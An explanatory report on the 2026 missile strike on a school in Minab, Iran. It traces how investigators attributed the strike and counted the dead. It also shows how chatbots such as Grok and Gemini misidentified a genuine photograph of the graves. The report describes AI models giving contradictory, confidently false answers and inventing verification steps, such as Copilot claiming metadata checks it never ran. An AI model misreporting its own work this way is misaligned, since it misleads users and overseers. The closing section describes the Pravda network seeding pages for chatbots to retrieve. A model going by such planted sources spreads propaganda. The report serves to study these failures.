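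Investigators first had to work out where people had filmed the aftermath. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), published on 2 March, describes how a journalist searched online for frames from one video and found no copy older than 28 February. A source had mentioned a Revolutionary Guards naval base on Resalat Boulevard, so the journalist searched satellite images of that road for a matching building. Two other investigators, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates. The journalist had seen someone else's match on Telegram before finishing, so the searches may not have been fully independent. That matters less than it would with witnesses, because anyone can compare the video with the satellite image. The journalist still considered it an open question who had attacked the school.

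Some supporters of Iran's former monarchy were already claiming that a failed Guards rocket had fallen on the school, and they shared a picture of the supposed launch. The picture showed snow-capped mountains, which are not visible from Minab, and another investigator traced it to Zanjan, about 800 miles away. They then shared a screenshot in which the Guards seemed to confess, but it came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel. Discrediting the picture and the screenshot removed the evidence for a misfire but, as with the Evin clip, did not prove that no misfire had happened.

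The damage was much better evidence against a misfire. By 7 March, Human Rights Watch had found from satellite images that weapons had directly hit at least eight structures in the compound, including the school, and that several had gone in through the roof. A failed rocket could hit one building by chance, but not eight. Human Rights Watch concluded that the attacker, which it did not name, had used accurate guided weapons. Other counts range from five to thirteen, partly because some investigators counted impact points and others counted damaged structures, but even five separate hits are hard to explain as an accident.

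President Trump told reporters the same day that Iran had struck the school, reasoning that Iranian munitions "have no accuracy whatsoever". If they are that inaccurate, Iran probably wasn't responsible, because its weapons would have scattered across the town instead of hitting one building after another in the same compound.

Israel was the other suspect. Its military told Human Rights Watch that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area, but an accused party would probably say that anyway. American officials supplied better evidence. On 2 March General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the US Navy had fired Tomahawk cruise missiles in southern Iran on the first day, and two days later he showed a map of strikes that included Minab. These disclosures were more credible because he was describing the campaign's progress, not answering an accusation. *Trump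 blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) reports that by 5 March The New York Times had concluded from satellite images, videos and such statements that American forces had probably hit the school. By the end of that week, a careful judge could have been about 90% sure that they had.

### A missile that hit the base next door

On 8 March, Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency published a seven-second video of a missile diving into a building. The caption, reproduced in GBH's copy of an NPR report (2026), wrongly said that this was the moment of the strike on the school. Brumfiel (2026) pointed out in *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* that the missile probably hit the Guards' medical clinic, and that smoke was already rising from the direction of the school.

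Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks, though Britain, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands also have them. Trump suggested that Iran might have some too. The weapons researcher Jeffrey Lewis said that the missile in the video did not look like any known Iranian design.

The video is therefore strong evidence that the United States attacked the base, but it does not show what hit the school. *US missile hit military base near Iran school, video analysis shows*, by Thomas and Sardarizadeh for BBC Verify, kept to that distinction. A Sky News report, carried in Coast FM's *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026), said the video suggested a Tomahawk had hit the school itself. A Tomahawk probably did hit the school, but the video alone could not support that claim.

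To link the strike on the school to the strike on the base, investigators needed evidence that one attack had hit both. Human Rights Watch had verified a video filmed beside the school just after the strike, in which smoke also rises from two other parts of the compound, so the school and the base were attacked at about the same time. The school was also hit directly. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* reports that the nearest target in the base was about 74 metres away and that much of the school's roof had collapsed in flat layers, which indicates a weapon from above.

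An invented example shows how much this evidence is worth. Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is only a 2% chance that the Americans would include a school building in an attack on the base. If they did include it, a direct hit is very likely, say 95%. If they did not, an unrelated weapon had to fall on the school in the same 84 minutes, which might have a chance of one in a thousand. The odds that the American attack included the school are then

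(0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 19

or about 95%. The calculation leaves out a stray American missile meant for the base, which would change the explanation but not the culprit.

A starting probability of 2% looks too low given the building's history. In 2013 it stood inside the base. By 2016 a wall separated it from the rest, the watchtowers beside it were gone, and it had its own entrances from the street. An attacker with old data could easily have listed it as a military building. If the judge starts at 10% instead, the result is 99%.

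MiGFlug's *Two Waves Over Minab* summarises Bellingcat's analysis of two more videos, which Iran's Foreign Ministry released later. One shows about ten Tomahawks hitting the compound within 50 seconds. The other shows a separate wave hitting the clinic and at least two other buildings. The missile in Mehr's video probably belonged to this separate wave, and so came some time after the strike on the school. This makes Mehr's video weaker evidence about the school than it first seemed, but the footage of about ten Tomahawks leaves the overall evidence stronger than before.

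No public video shows a missile hitting the school. On 9 March Iran's state broadcaster published pictures of fragments that it said came from the missile that hit the school, and The New York Times found a US Defense Department code on them. Amnesty International agreed that the fragments looked like parts of a Tomahawk, but could not confirm that one had hit the school. Fragments of a missile that hit the base next door would have looked the same.

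### How investigators used Iranian footage

Iran wanted the world to blame the United States, and because it had shut down the internet, it controlled much of what video got out. Investigators ignored Mehr's caption and used only what they could check. Bellingcat compared the trees, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images, used the shadows to check the time of day, and found no signs of AI or editing. NPR located the camera at a housing development under construction across the street and recognised the sign at the clinic's entrance.

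Brumfiel also argued that AI-generated videos rarely contain the details of an obscure place, but the Evin clip makes that argument less reassuring. A forger could also have matched the damage, because Mehr published its video eight days after the strike, when satellite images of the damaged clinic were already public.

The best reason to believe the video is that the accused government had already published evidence consistent with it. Caine had spoken of Tomahawks in southern Iran six days earlier. US Navy photographs from 28 February, described in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, show a Tomahawk leaving the destroyer USS Spruance. The two governments were at war and had opposite interests in the finding, so they had no shared reason to fabricate evidence of the same missile.

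These checks cannot show what Iran left out. Iran could release every video of an American missile and hold back anything that showed soldiers using the buildings. Human Rights Watch found no sign of military use of the school, but could not safely speak to witnesses.

### What anonymous officials added

On 11 March The New York Times (2026), citing officials and others familiar with the findings, all unnamed, reported that a military investigation had reached the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. These sources said that Central Command, which was running the war, had created the coordinates from outdated data in which the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military target. The Pentagon itself had published nothing, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* cited two unnamed officials, one of whom called the strike a "targeting error".

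These leaks were good evidence about who hit the school. The officials were contradicting their own president and had no obvious reason to falsely blame their own military. The White House press secretary answered only that the investigation was still going on. Someone who was about 97% confident after Mehr's video that the US military hit the school could reasonably have gone above 99%.

The leaks were weaker evidence about the cause, because several agencies might share the blame and each had an interest in how the story was told. In later leaks, unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that target information was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). An official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as long as seven years ago, but that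 the discovery had not reached the people who chose targets. Both accounts may be true, but the first mainly blames the commanders and the second mainly blames the way agencies share information.

The accounts of AI's role are harder to reconcile. The military was using the Maven Smart System, which works with Anthropic's model Claude to identify points of interest. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished report blamed over-reliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. The investigators may have learned more in between, or one set of sources may have been wrong or protecting somebody, but nobody outside the government can tell which without the report.

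A leak usually gives only a conclusion, whereas a published report would set out evidence that others could test, as the Hague court's judgment did for MH17. Readers cannot tell whether The New York Times and The Intercept spoke to the same officials, which would make their two articles one source. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch then cited The New York Times on the outdated data. In its release of 12 March, Human Rights Watch accurately called these "reported findings", but its Washington director went on to treat them as established. An AI model that searches for the cause of the strike will find many pages that blame old intelligence, and a large share of them rely on the same few anonymous people. The satellite images independently support that explanation, because they show that the building used to be part of the base.

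### The UN finding and the wording of confidence

On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran announced that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission had described that threshold in a 2025 report as the usual standard of proof for UN investigative bodies. A criminal court requires stronger proof, so it would be wrong to report the finding as a verdict.

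The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This does not mean that the attackers knew it was a school, since they could have deliberately hit a building they mistook for a barracks. The title of Al Jazeera's *Iran girls school targeting likely deliberate* (2026) is easy to misread as saying that they knew. The mission named the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, not that of deliberately attacking civilians.

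The mission also found that missiles hit the school twice in quick succession, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Two medics and a bereaved parent had described this six months earlier in Middle East Eye's *Iranian girls killed by ‘double-tap’ strikes on Minab school* (2026). The US State Department said it gave the report no credibility because the administration had left the Human Rights Council, a reason that does not address the evidence.

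| Date in 2026 | Source | Conclusion about the attacker | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | New Lines Magazine | Open question | Videos of the aftermath |
| 7 March | Human Rights Watch | Guided weapons, no attacker named | Satellite images, videos, photographs |
| 9 March | Thomas and Sardarizadeh | An American missile hit the base | Mehr's video |
| 11 March | The New York Times | United States responsible (preliminary) | Unnamed officials |
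| March | Amnesty International | United States responsible, "likely" with a Tomahawk | Images, interviews, press reports |
| 17 September | Associated Press, on the UN mission | "Reasonable grounds" to believe it was the United States | Interviews, images, munitions analysis |

The outside investigators worded their findings more firmly as the evidence improved, and officials' accounts then agreed with them about who the attacker was. The investigators were still right to be cautious early on, because anyone who confidently accused the United States on 2 March would have been guessing, even though the accusation was correct.

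### The unreleased report

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 10 March that open sources were not the place to determine what happened, but his department has not given the public a better source. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command kept it. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding the findings. Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

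The delay is some evidence about what the report contains. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Pentagon would withhold a report for this long 60% of the time if the report blamed the United States and 10% of the time if it cleared the United States. The delay then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a report that blames the United States. It does not help much in working out the details of the report, because the Pentagon might withhold any embarrassing explanation.

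Trump's position kept changing. In June he said of the strike, "I don't think it was us". In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but suggested without evidence that images of the missile fragments could be "AI generated". He was relying on the liar's dividend, but this did little to weaken the case against the United States, which does not depend on the fragments.

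In December 2026 a judge can be more than 99% sure that American missiles hit the school, and perhaps 90% sure that outdated data was a main cause. How much AI contributed is still an open question.

### Counting the dead

The Iranian Red Crescent reported a death toll of at least 108 on the first day and 153 on the second. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths by 4 March, and The New York Times cited Iranian officials as saying that at least 175 people had died. The local prosecutor's final count is 156.

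Early death tolls often rise as rescuers dig. At Minab, the explosions had also left many bodies in pieces, so hospital staff could not simply count them. It was also unclear whom the totals covered. The prosecutor's total of 156 consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. A count that left out the unborn child, or anyone killed elsewhere in the compound, would be lower.

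Some of the differences are plain errors. On 3 March an Iranian judicial news agency announced at least 110 dead children, 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. CNN later wrote that state media had reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, probably mistaking the total for the number of children. The UN mission said on 4 March that most of the victims appeared to be schoolgirls, according to TimesLIVE's *Iran war breaks UN Charter, strike on school shocking* (2026). The prosecutor's count, however, has 73 boys and 47 girls.

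The figure of 168 also became a political symbol. Iran's footballers wore it on pins when they arrived at the World Cup, and the country's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". That symbolism gave officials a reason not to correct the figure, so the prosecutor's lower figure deserves somewhat more trust than a higher one would.

A list of names is much easier to check than a total. Human Rights Watch began with 57 names from the county governor's office and matched some of them with photographs, caskets and body bags. It found 25 more names in a list from Iran's gymnastics federation and in pictures of the funerals, bringing its count to 82 within a week. It could not confirm that the rows of new graves in the town's cemetery all belonged to victims of the strike.

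Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, spent months extending this kind of work. It stores each source's original address, an archived copy and the date of capture, so that others can check an entry even after somebody deletes the post. In one saved post, the writer warns that a genuine video of a damaged school came from Aybek, hundreds of miles from Minab. By July the group had identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults. Among the adults were 26 staff members and five parents who had each lost at least one child.

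Airwars puts the death toll between 157, the number of victims it could name, and 168, which matches the toll from state media. Much of the material came through Iranian officials and media, so the record is not fully independent of the government. But Iran had little reason to risk inventing victims when so many children had died, since no relative, classmate or neighbour would have met an invented child. The list is more likely to omit victims than to include invented ones, because some bodies were unrecognisable and families were afraid to speak to outsiders.

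## The Minab graves photograph: checking what chatbots say about images

On 2 March 2026, two days after missiles hit the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of graves being dug. Users asked chatbots where the picture came from. Gemini, Google's chatbot, placed it in Turkey in 2023. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, placed it in Jakarta in 2021. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records these answers as false claims about an authentic photograph.

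Readers can check an answer like this without special software, and journalists and human rights researchers have already publicly done most of the checking for this picture.

### Checking the two answers

"This is Jakarta in 2021" gives the picture a date and a location, suggests that the graves were for COVID-19 victims, and implies that the picture is not of Minab. The date is the best claim to test first, because a single copy from before 28 February 2026 would rule out Minab, whichever city the picture came from.

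The two chatbots contradicted each other, so at least one of them was wrong. Grok also gave other users a different explanation of the same images, according to ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*. Asking twice can therefore expose an unreliable answer, but matching answers don't prove a claim, because two chatbots may rely on the same false post. On 3 March, for example, an Indian lawyer, Shashank Shekhar Jha, falsely wrote that the picture showed Indonesia during COVID. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that his post had more than 600,000 views. It is unclear whether he took the idea from a chatbot, or whether Grok took it from posts like his.

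The next step is to open whatever source the chatbot cites. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) describes Grok's answers about a video of the damaged school. Grok told one user that the video came from a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Asked for proof, it linked to an NBC News broadcast from 2014, but the footage there looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the crowds, the smoke and a silver car "all match exactly". It told other users that the video came from Kabul in 2021, and later that it came from Minab and matched "100%". Only the last answer was right. The reporter Nilo Tabrizy had already matched the building to a location in Minab, and DW confirmed that the footage was genuine. Grok used equally confident wording each time, so users couldn't tell from its confidence which answer was right.

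An overseer can then ask what investigators should find if the chatbot is right, and what they should find if it is wrong.

| Check | If the picture is from Jakarta or Turkey | If it is from Minab in March 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search | Copies from 2021 or 2023 | No copies from before the strike | Traced to posts from early March 2026 |
| Satellite images of Minab's cemetery | No match with the picture | New graves in the same plot | New graves in the same plot by 4 March |
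| Other pictures and videos | More views of the burial from that year | More views of the cemetery in early March | Video and photographs from Minab, 2–3 March |

Satellite images provide the strongest of these results. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined images of Minab's Hermud cemetery, about 3.5 kilometres from the school. Those from 1 March show prepared soil in one plot, and those from 4 March show rows of new graves in its upper half. The same plot appears in the photographs and videos of the burial. The satellite images came from Planet Labs, an American company with no reason to help Iran. Alt News also matched one of the burial photographs to the cemetery on Google Maps.

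The exact time the digging started is less certain. Human Rights Watch says it began in the afternoon of 1 March, but also describes prepared soil in an image taken less than 24 hours after the attack, which would have to be from that morning. The chatbots' claims were off by years, so they are wrong whichever time is correct.

Invented figures show how much the checks are worth together. Suppose a reverse image search finds an earlier copy of an old news photograph nine times in ten. A new photograph has no earlier copy to find, so an empty search is ten times as probable if the picture is new. Suppose also that a picture of the Minab burial would match the plot 95% of the time, and an unrelated picture of graves one time in a thousand, which gives a likelihood ratio of 950. A reader who trusted the chatbots and gave Minab only a 10% chance would then have odds of

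(1 ÷ 9) × 10 × 950 ≈ 1,056

to 1 in favour of Minab, or about 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that the picture is either the Minab burial or a real burial somewhere else. A forger who knew the cemetery could have generated a picture that passed both tests. But the satellite images show that Iran was digging real graves there, so it had little reason to fake a photograph of them. A forger would also have had to match the other views of the scene. Iran's state news agency IRNA published a video of the digging on 2 March. Aerial pictures published that day show at least 100 grave sites, with machines at work on 83 of them. A photograph of the funerals on 3 March shows 14 caskets already in the graves.

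Almost all of this footage came from Iranian officials or media, so it doesn't count as several independent sources. Reuters distributed the graves photograph and several Indian news sites used it, but Reuters credited it to an Iranian government media office and a news agency.

It is also unknown whether every grave was for a victim of the strike, and Human Rights Watch noted reports of at least two funerals outside Minab. Araghchi's caption was also wrong, because he wrote that the graves were for "more than 160 innocent young girls", but the prosecutor later counted 156 dead, 47 of them girls. An overseer can therefore be more than 99% sure that the photograph shows Minab's cemetery in early March 2026 and still reject Araghchi's caption.

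### How false doubts help the party responsible

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some accounts in the Iranian diaspora opposition immediately called the photograph AI-generated. It treats the case as an example of the liar's dividend, a term from 2018 for the advantage a guilty party gains when people dismiss real evidence as fake.

Doubt about the Minab photograph benefited the United States, which very probably carried out the strike, though the people who cast doubt on it were mostly not American officials. Opponents of the Iranian government had their own reasons to doubt anything its foreign minister, Araghchi, posted. The government had spent years dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. Distrusting Araghchi was sensible, but it was a reason to check the photograph rather than reject it, and the checks do not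 depend on his word.

A chatbot can make this kind of doubt more persuasive because it seems neutral, whereas readers can see that an opposition account has an interest in the matter. An answer that gives a city and a year also sounds like the result of a search. A wrong answer can also turn readers against whoever published the picture. In July 2025, the news agency AFP photographed a starving child in Gaza. Grok misidentified the picture as one from Yemen in 2016, and internet users accused the French newspaper Libération, which had printed it, of manipulation (AFP report in Al-Monitor, 2025).

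Fakes made in sympathy with the victims can have a similar effect, because anyone who wants to dismiss the real graves can point to them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, examined an image of mourners leaning over body bags, which a British member of parliament had shared as a picture of the Minab funerals. The forensics specialist Siwei Lyu found that it was AI-generated. Several of the shrouds carried the same portrait, and some portraits were only smears. The earliest account Full Fact found sharing the image said it had done so "symbolically".

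Other people make such fakes on purpose. In April 2024, somebody used AI to give an injured man a third leg in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, and others shared the result as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims are artificial. The investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation works even if someone later disproves it, because by then people have already formed an opinion. This is plausible, but the case of the graves photograph doesn't show how large the effect is. The 600,000 views of Jha's post include people who disbelieved him, and nobody knows how many readers changed their minds after seeing a correction.

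### Tests on real and fake pictures

A 2025 test suggests the mistakes about the graves were not a fluke. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten professional news photographs and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of the 280 answers, or 5%, had the place, date and photographer all correct. The standard was demanding, since a chatbot could recognise a flood in Valencia and still miss the photographer's name. But a fact-checker could have found all three fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

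Each model also called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mislabeled six of the ten this way. Even if it also flagged every AI-generated picture, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, which is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. With only ten photographs, the true false-alarm rate could be well above or below 60%.

A much larger collection of answers comes from the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* draws on about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to identify posts about the conflict and found nearly 130,000. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation or verification, so checking claims was a large part of how people used Grok.

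The researchers did not score all 130,000 posts for accuracy. Their best figures concern a single AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X attached a community note (a correction written by users), 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also said the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

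If each reply had a 31% chance of endorsing the video, the chance that at least one of ten people who asked would get an endorsement is 1 − 0.69^10, or about 98%. Anyone who wanted to promote the video could therefore keep asking and post the answer they liked.

Grok's answers became more accurate after the community note appeared, though it still called the video real in some replies. It cited the note 67 times. Those correct answers came from the people who wrote the note, so a reader who saw both the note and Grok's reply had only one source.

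Accurate news reports could also mislead Grok. In several replies about another fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it cited reports by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN that Iran had attacked Israel, and concluded that the video appeared real. Editors had made the same mistake with the Evin clip when they treated a real strike as evidence that the fake recording of it was real.

Grok was sometimes cautious, however. DFRLab examined more than 170 of its replies to users who asked whether an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, and found that Grok consistently replied that it could not verify the claim.

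### Full Fact's trial and the companies' objections

Full Fact began the most recent of these image tests in February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

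The list of errors has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards, and many cover wrong answers from more than one model. Of the first 33, 27 concern pictures or videos, 23 involve Grok, and seven involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the trial. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral, apparently the one with the repeated portraits. Users who relied on Grok could have believed that image and dismissed the real photograph of the graves.

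Full Fact chose claims it was about to debunk, so most of the pictures were fake or had the wrong caption. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how often chatbots reject genuine pictures. It did find one such error, when Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes another, in which Grok repeatedly claimed that a genuine photograph of a fire in Glasgow was artificial.

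Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel that most people never use. This is a fair criticism of applying the results to the Gemini app, because Full Fact says it cannot tell which version people get there. The complaint that the models were out of date applies better to the two 2.5 models than to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also made errors.

Google added that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this test after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were already online and a chatbot with web search could find them. Several models in Full Fact's own trial corrected themselves this way. Google's test doesn't show how the website would have answered on the day a fake first spread, which is when people most need help.

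OpenAI also objected to the use of the developer channel. Its stronger objection was that Full Fact's questions contained links to social media posts instead of the picture or video files. A model that cannot open a link may guess from the words around it. This could explain some odd answers, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's description of an AI-generated picture of a political rally as "the back of a bus". If so, the trial partly measured how models behave when they cannot see a picture. Guessing is still a fault, because a chatbot that hasn't seen a picture should say so, but it is a different fault from misjudging a picture.

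Neither company's objections do much to excuse Grok's errors. Grok made the Glasgow and Minab errors in public on X, where people use it, and X did not respond to Full Fact. In a better trial, researchers would upload the files to the ordinary apps before any fact check appeared, include genuine pictures, and report how many questions they asked. Full Fact is developing a benchmark for chatbots that could do some of this.

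### Leading questions and different languages

A user's wording can lead a chatbot to a false answer. Staff at WITNESS, writing for the Reuters Institute, gave Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. Gemini identified it correctly when they asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that the photograph showed the Los Angeles fires and asked Gemini to confirm this, it placed the scene in Los Angeles and invented details.

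Clues inside a picture can also mislead chatbots. WITNESS altered a photograph of the 2024 floods in Spain by adding an Arabic sign and military uniforms, and Gemini confidently placed it in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake. ChatGPT named no country at first, but it relied heavily on the sign and offered to search for floods in Arabic-speaking countries. These were individual demonstrations, so they show that such errors can happen, but not how often.

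The language of the question may also matter. ASL19, which runs the Persian fact-checking service Factnameh, describes an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic. Both answers were wrong. Language may not explain the difference, since Grok also changed its answers within one language.

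Factnameh and its partner Gazzetta compared models more systematically, using text questions about Iranian politics instead of images. They withdrew their first results after discovering that their platform had switched some models to a different search engine without notice. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* reports the new version, from August 2026. The researchers put 36 Persian and 12 English questions to seven models. All seven answered using one shared search engine, and five also answered using their own search tools. Each model answered each question twice in each setting, for a total of 48 × 2 × (5 + 7) = 1,152 answers.

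When Gemini could use its own search, it did so for only 21% of the Persian questions and 54% of the same questions in English. This could matter a great deal for a picture like the one from Minab, because a model that doesn't search has to answer from its training data, which cannot include a burial from the previous week.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers in this study. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 1 meant the answer agreed with the Iranian state's account and 3 meant it challenged that account. When models used their own search, average scores differed by 0.67 to 1.08 points between questions in the government's vocabulary and questions in the opposition's. With the shared search engine, the gap reached 1.5 points for some models, probably because a question in the government's vocabulary retrieves pages that use the same words.

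When the researchers reran the questions, between 4% and 21% received a different score, so a difference between one pair of answers in two languages is weak evidence that the language caused it. The scores also measure political slant, not accuracy. They were assigned by a version of Claude, which was among the systems in the study. It did not see which model had written each answer, but the researchers had no second human scorer to check its judgements.

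### Why a model can find the place and misjudge the picture

Models are much better at working out where somebody took a genuine photograph. In August 2025, Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of its own holiday photographs and scored each answer from 0 to 10 for precision and correctness. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google AI Mode did best and was the only model to recognise the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. GPT-5 did worse than OpenAI's older o4-mini-high, and two versions of GPT-5 placed the beach in France. Most of the models invented something at some point.

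In newer work, researchers at Georgia Tech built a test with Radu Casapu, the world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images. Their results suggest that the best models are now almost as good as the best players, but the models struggled to explain their reasoning. Casapu could support one of his guesses with a reason that an overseer can check. He pointed to flat, wide signposts, which are common in Spain but not in Portugal.

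Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) includes tests of finding people from fragments of information. Models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* describes a test that measures how far models' guesses fall from the true locations of 6,000 ground-level photographs and compares the models with human GeoGuessr players.

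These tests use only real photographs, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model can detect fakes. A model finds a location by recognising things in the picture, such as a type of signpost, a plant or a famous building, and a good fake contains the same things. When WITNESS generated an image of Times Square in the style of a security camera, ChatGPT and Gemini both called it genuine, citing the Coca-Cola billboard and the staircase. They had identified the place correctly, but the billboard was no better evidence of a real recording than the gate in the Evin clip. ChatGPT also suggested possible coordinates for an artificial video of the Gaza border.

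Chatbots have similar trouble with dates. WITNESS used AI to alter a picture of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, which had burned down in July 2025, restoring the building and adding a timestamp from that October. Gemini said the shadows and street activity fitted the timestamp. It mentioned the fire only when the testers asked whether the building still looked like that.

The graves photograph was genuine, but it was hard to identify because it contained few of the clues that models use to find a place, and the event was only days old. To identify it, a chatbot had to find that particular picture. Reverse image search does this by comparing colours, shapes and textures with those of stored pictures. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test seemed to describe a picture in words and then search for those words. One confused an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco with a kitchen in Ukraine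 damaged by shelling, because both pictures showed a partly collapsed ceiling. A description such as "rows of new graves seen from above" would fit Jakarta, Turkey and Minab equally well.

If a model then answers from its training data, the possible answers don't include a burial that happened later. Minab has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence in the photograph can raise, so the model picks the most similar disaster in its data. This fits the mistakes that Gemini and Grok made, but confirming it would require the companies to publish records of how the chatbots produced those answers.

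A chatbot's account of how it checked a photograph doesn't prove that its conclusion is right. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot claimed to have read a photograph's metadata, run several reverse image searches and consulted copyright records. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture in Moscow. The picture showed an earthquake in Myanmar, and the file Copilot received contained no such metadata. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of Gaza AI-generated, claiming that a thorough search had not found it in the news. An overseer should repeat such a search before giving it any weight.

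Chatbots are more useful for suggesting leads than for judging whether an image is real. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that users should ask a chatbot to describe only what it can see, read any visible text and list what is unclear. He advises against asking "Is this real?", because that pushes the model to guess. Even the narrower answers need checking. Grok misread a message about Epstein Island on a pictured missile as "Death to Israel".

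A suggested location is at least easy to test, because anyone can look it up on a map. Full Fact's *From London to Java* describes how ChatGPT gave the fact-checkers coordinates in Indonesia when they were investigating a viral video. On Google Street View, they found the gates of a school dormitory that appeared in a related clip. The place did not match the video they were checking, so they had to keep looking.

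## The Pravda network: false sources planted where models search

Some people publish false pages partly so that chatbots will find them. The best-known suspect is the Pravda ("truth" in Russian) network, a group of websites that republishes Russian state claims in dozens of languages. By contrast, nobody seems to have planned the chatbots' mistakes about the Minab graves.

### What the network publishes

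The network writes almost nothing itself. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and that about 40 of its 150 sites are in Russian and have names that refer to regions of Ukraine. According to Daily Declaration (2025), it started two months after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and now publishes in at least 46 languages for 49 countries. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, recounts that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and counted more than 190 sites.

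The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, estimated that the network publishes over 10,000 articles a day, or about 3.6 million a year. The group thought the true figure was higher, because its sample left out some of the busiest sites.

### Evidence that AI systems are the target

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably trying to influence AI systems more than human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Researchers call this tactic *LLM grooming*, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. The project inferred this aim from the network's behaviour, which could have other motives. For example, a contractor could also publish 10,000 articles a day to impress a funder. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that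 Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

There is more direct evidence that other Russian propagandists want to influence chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow and was known for his own fake local news sites, not for the Pravda network. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

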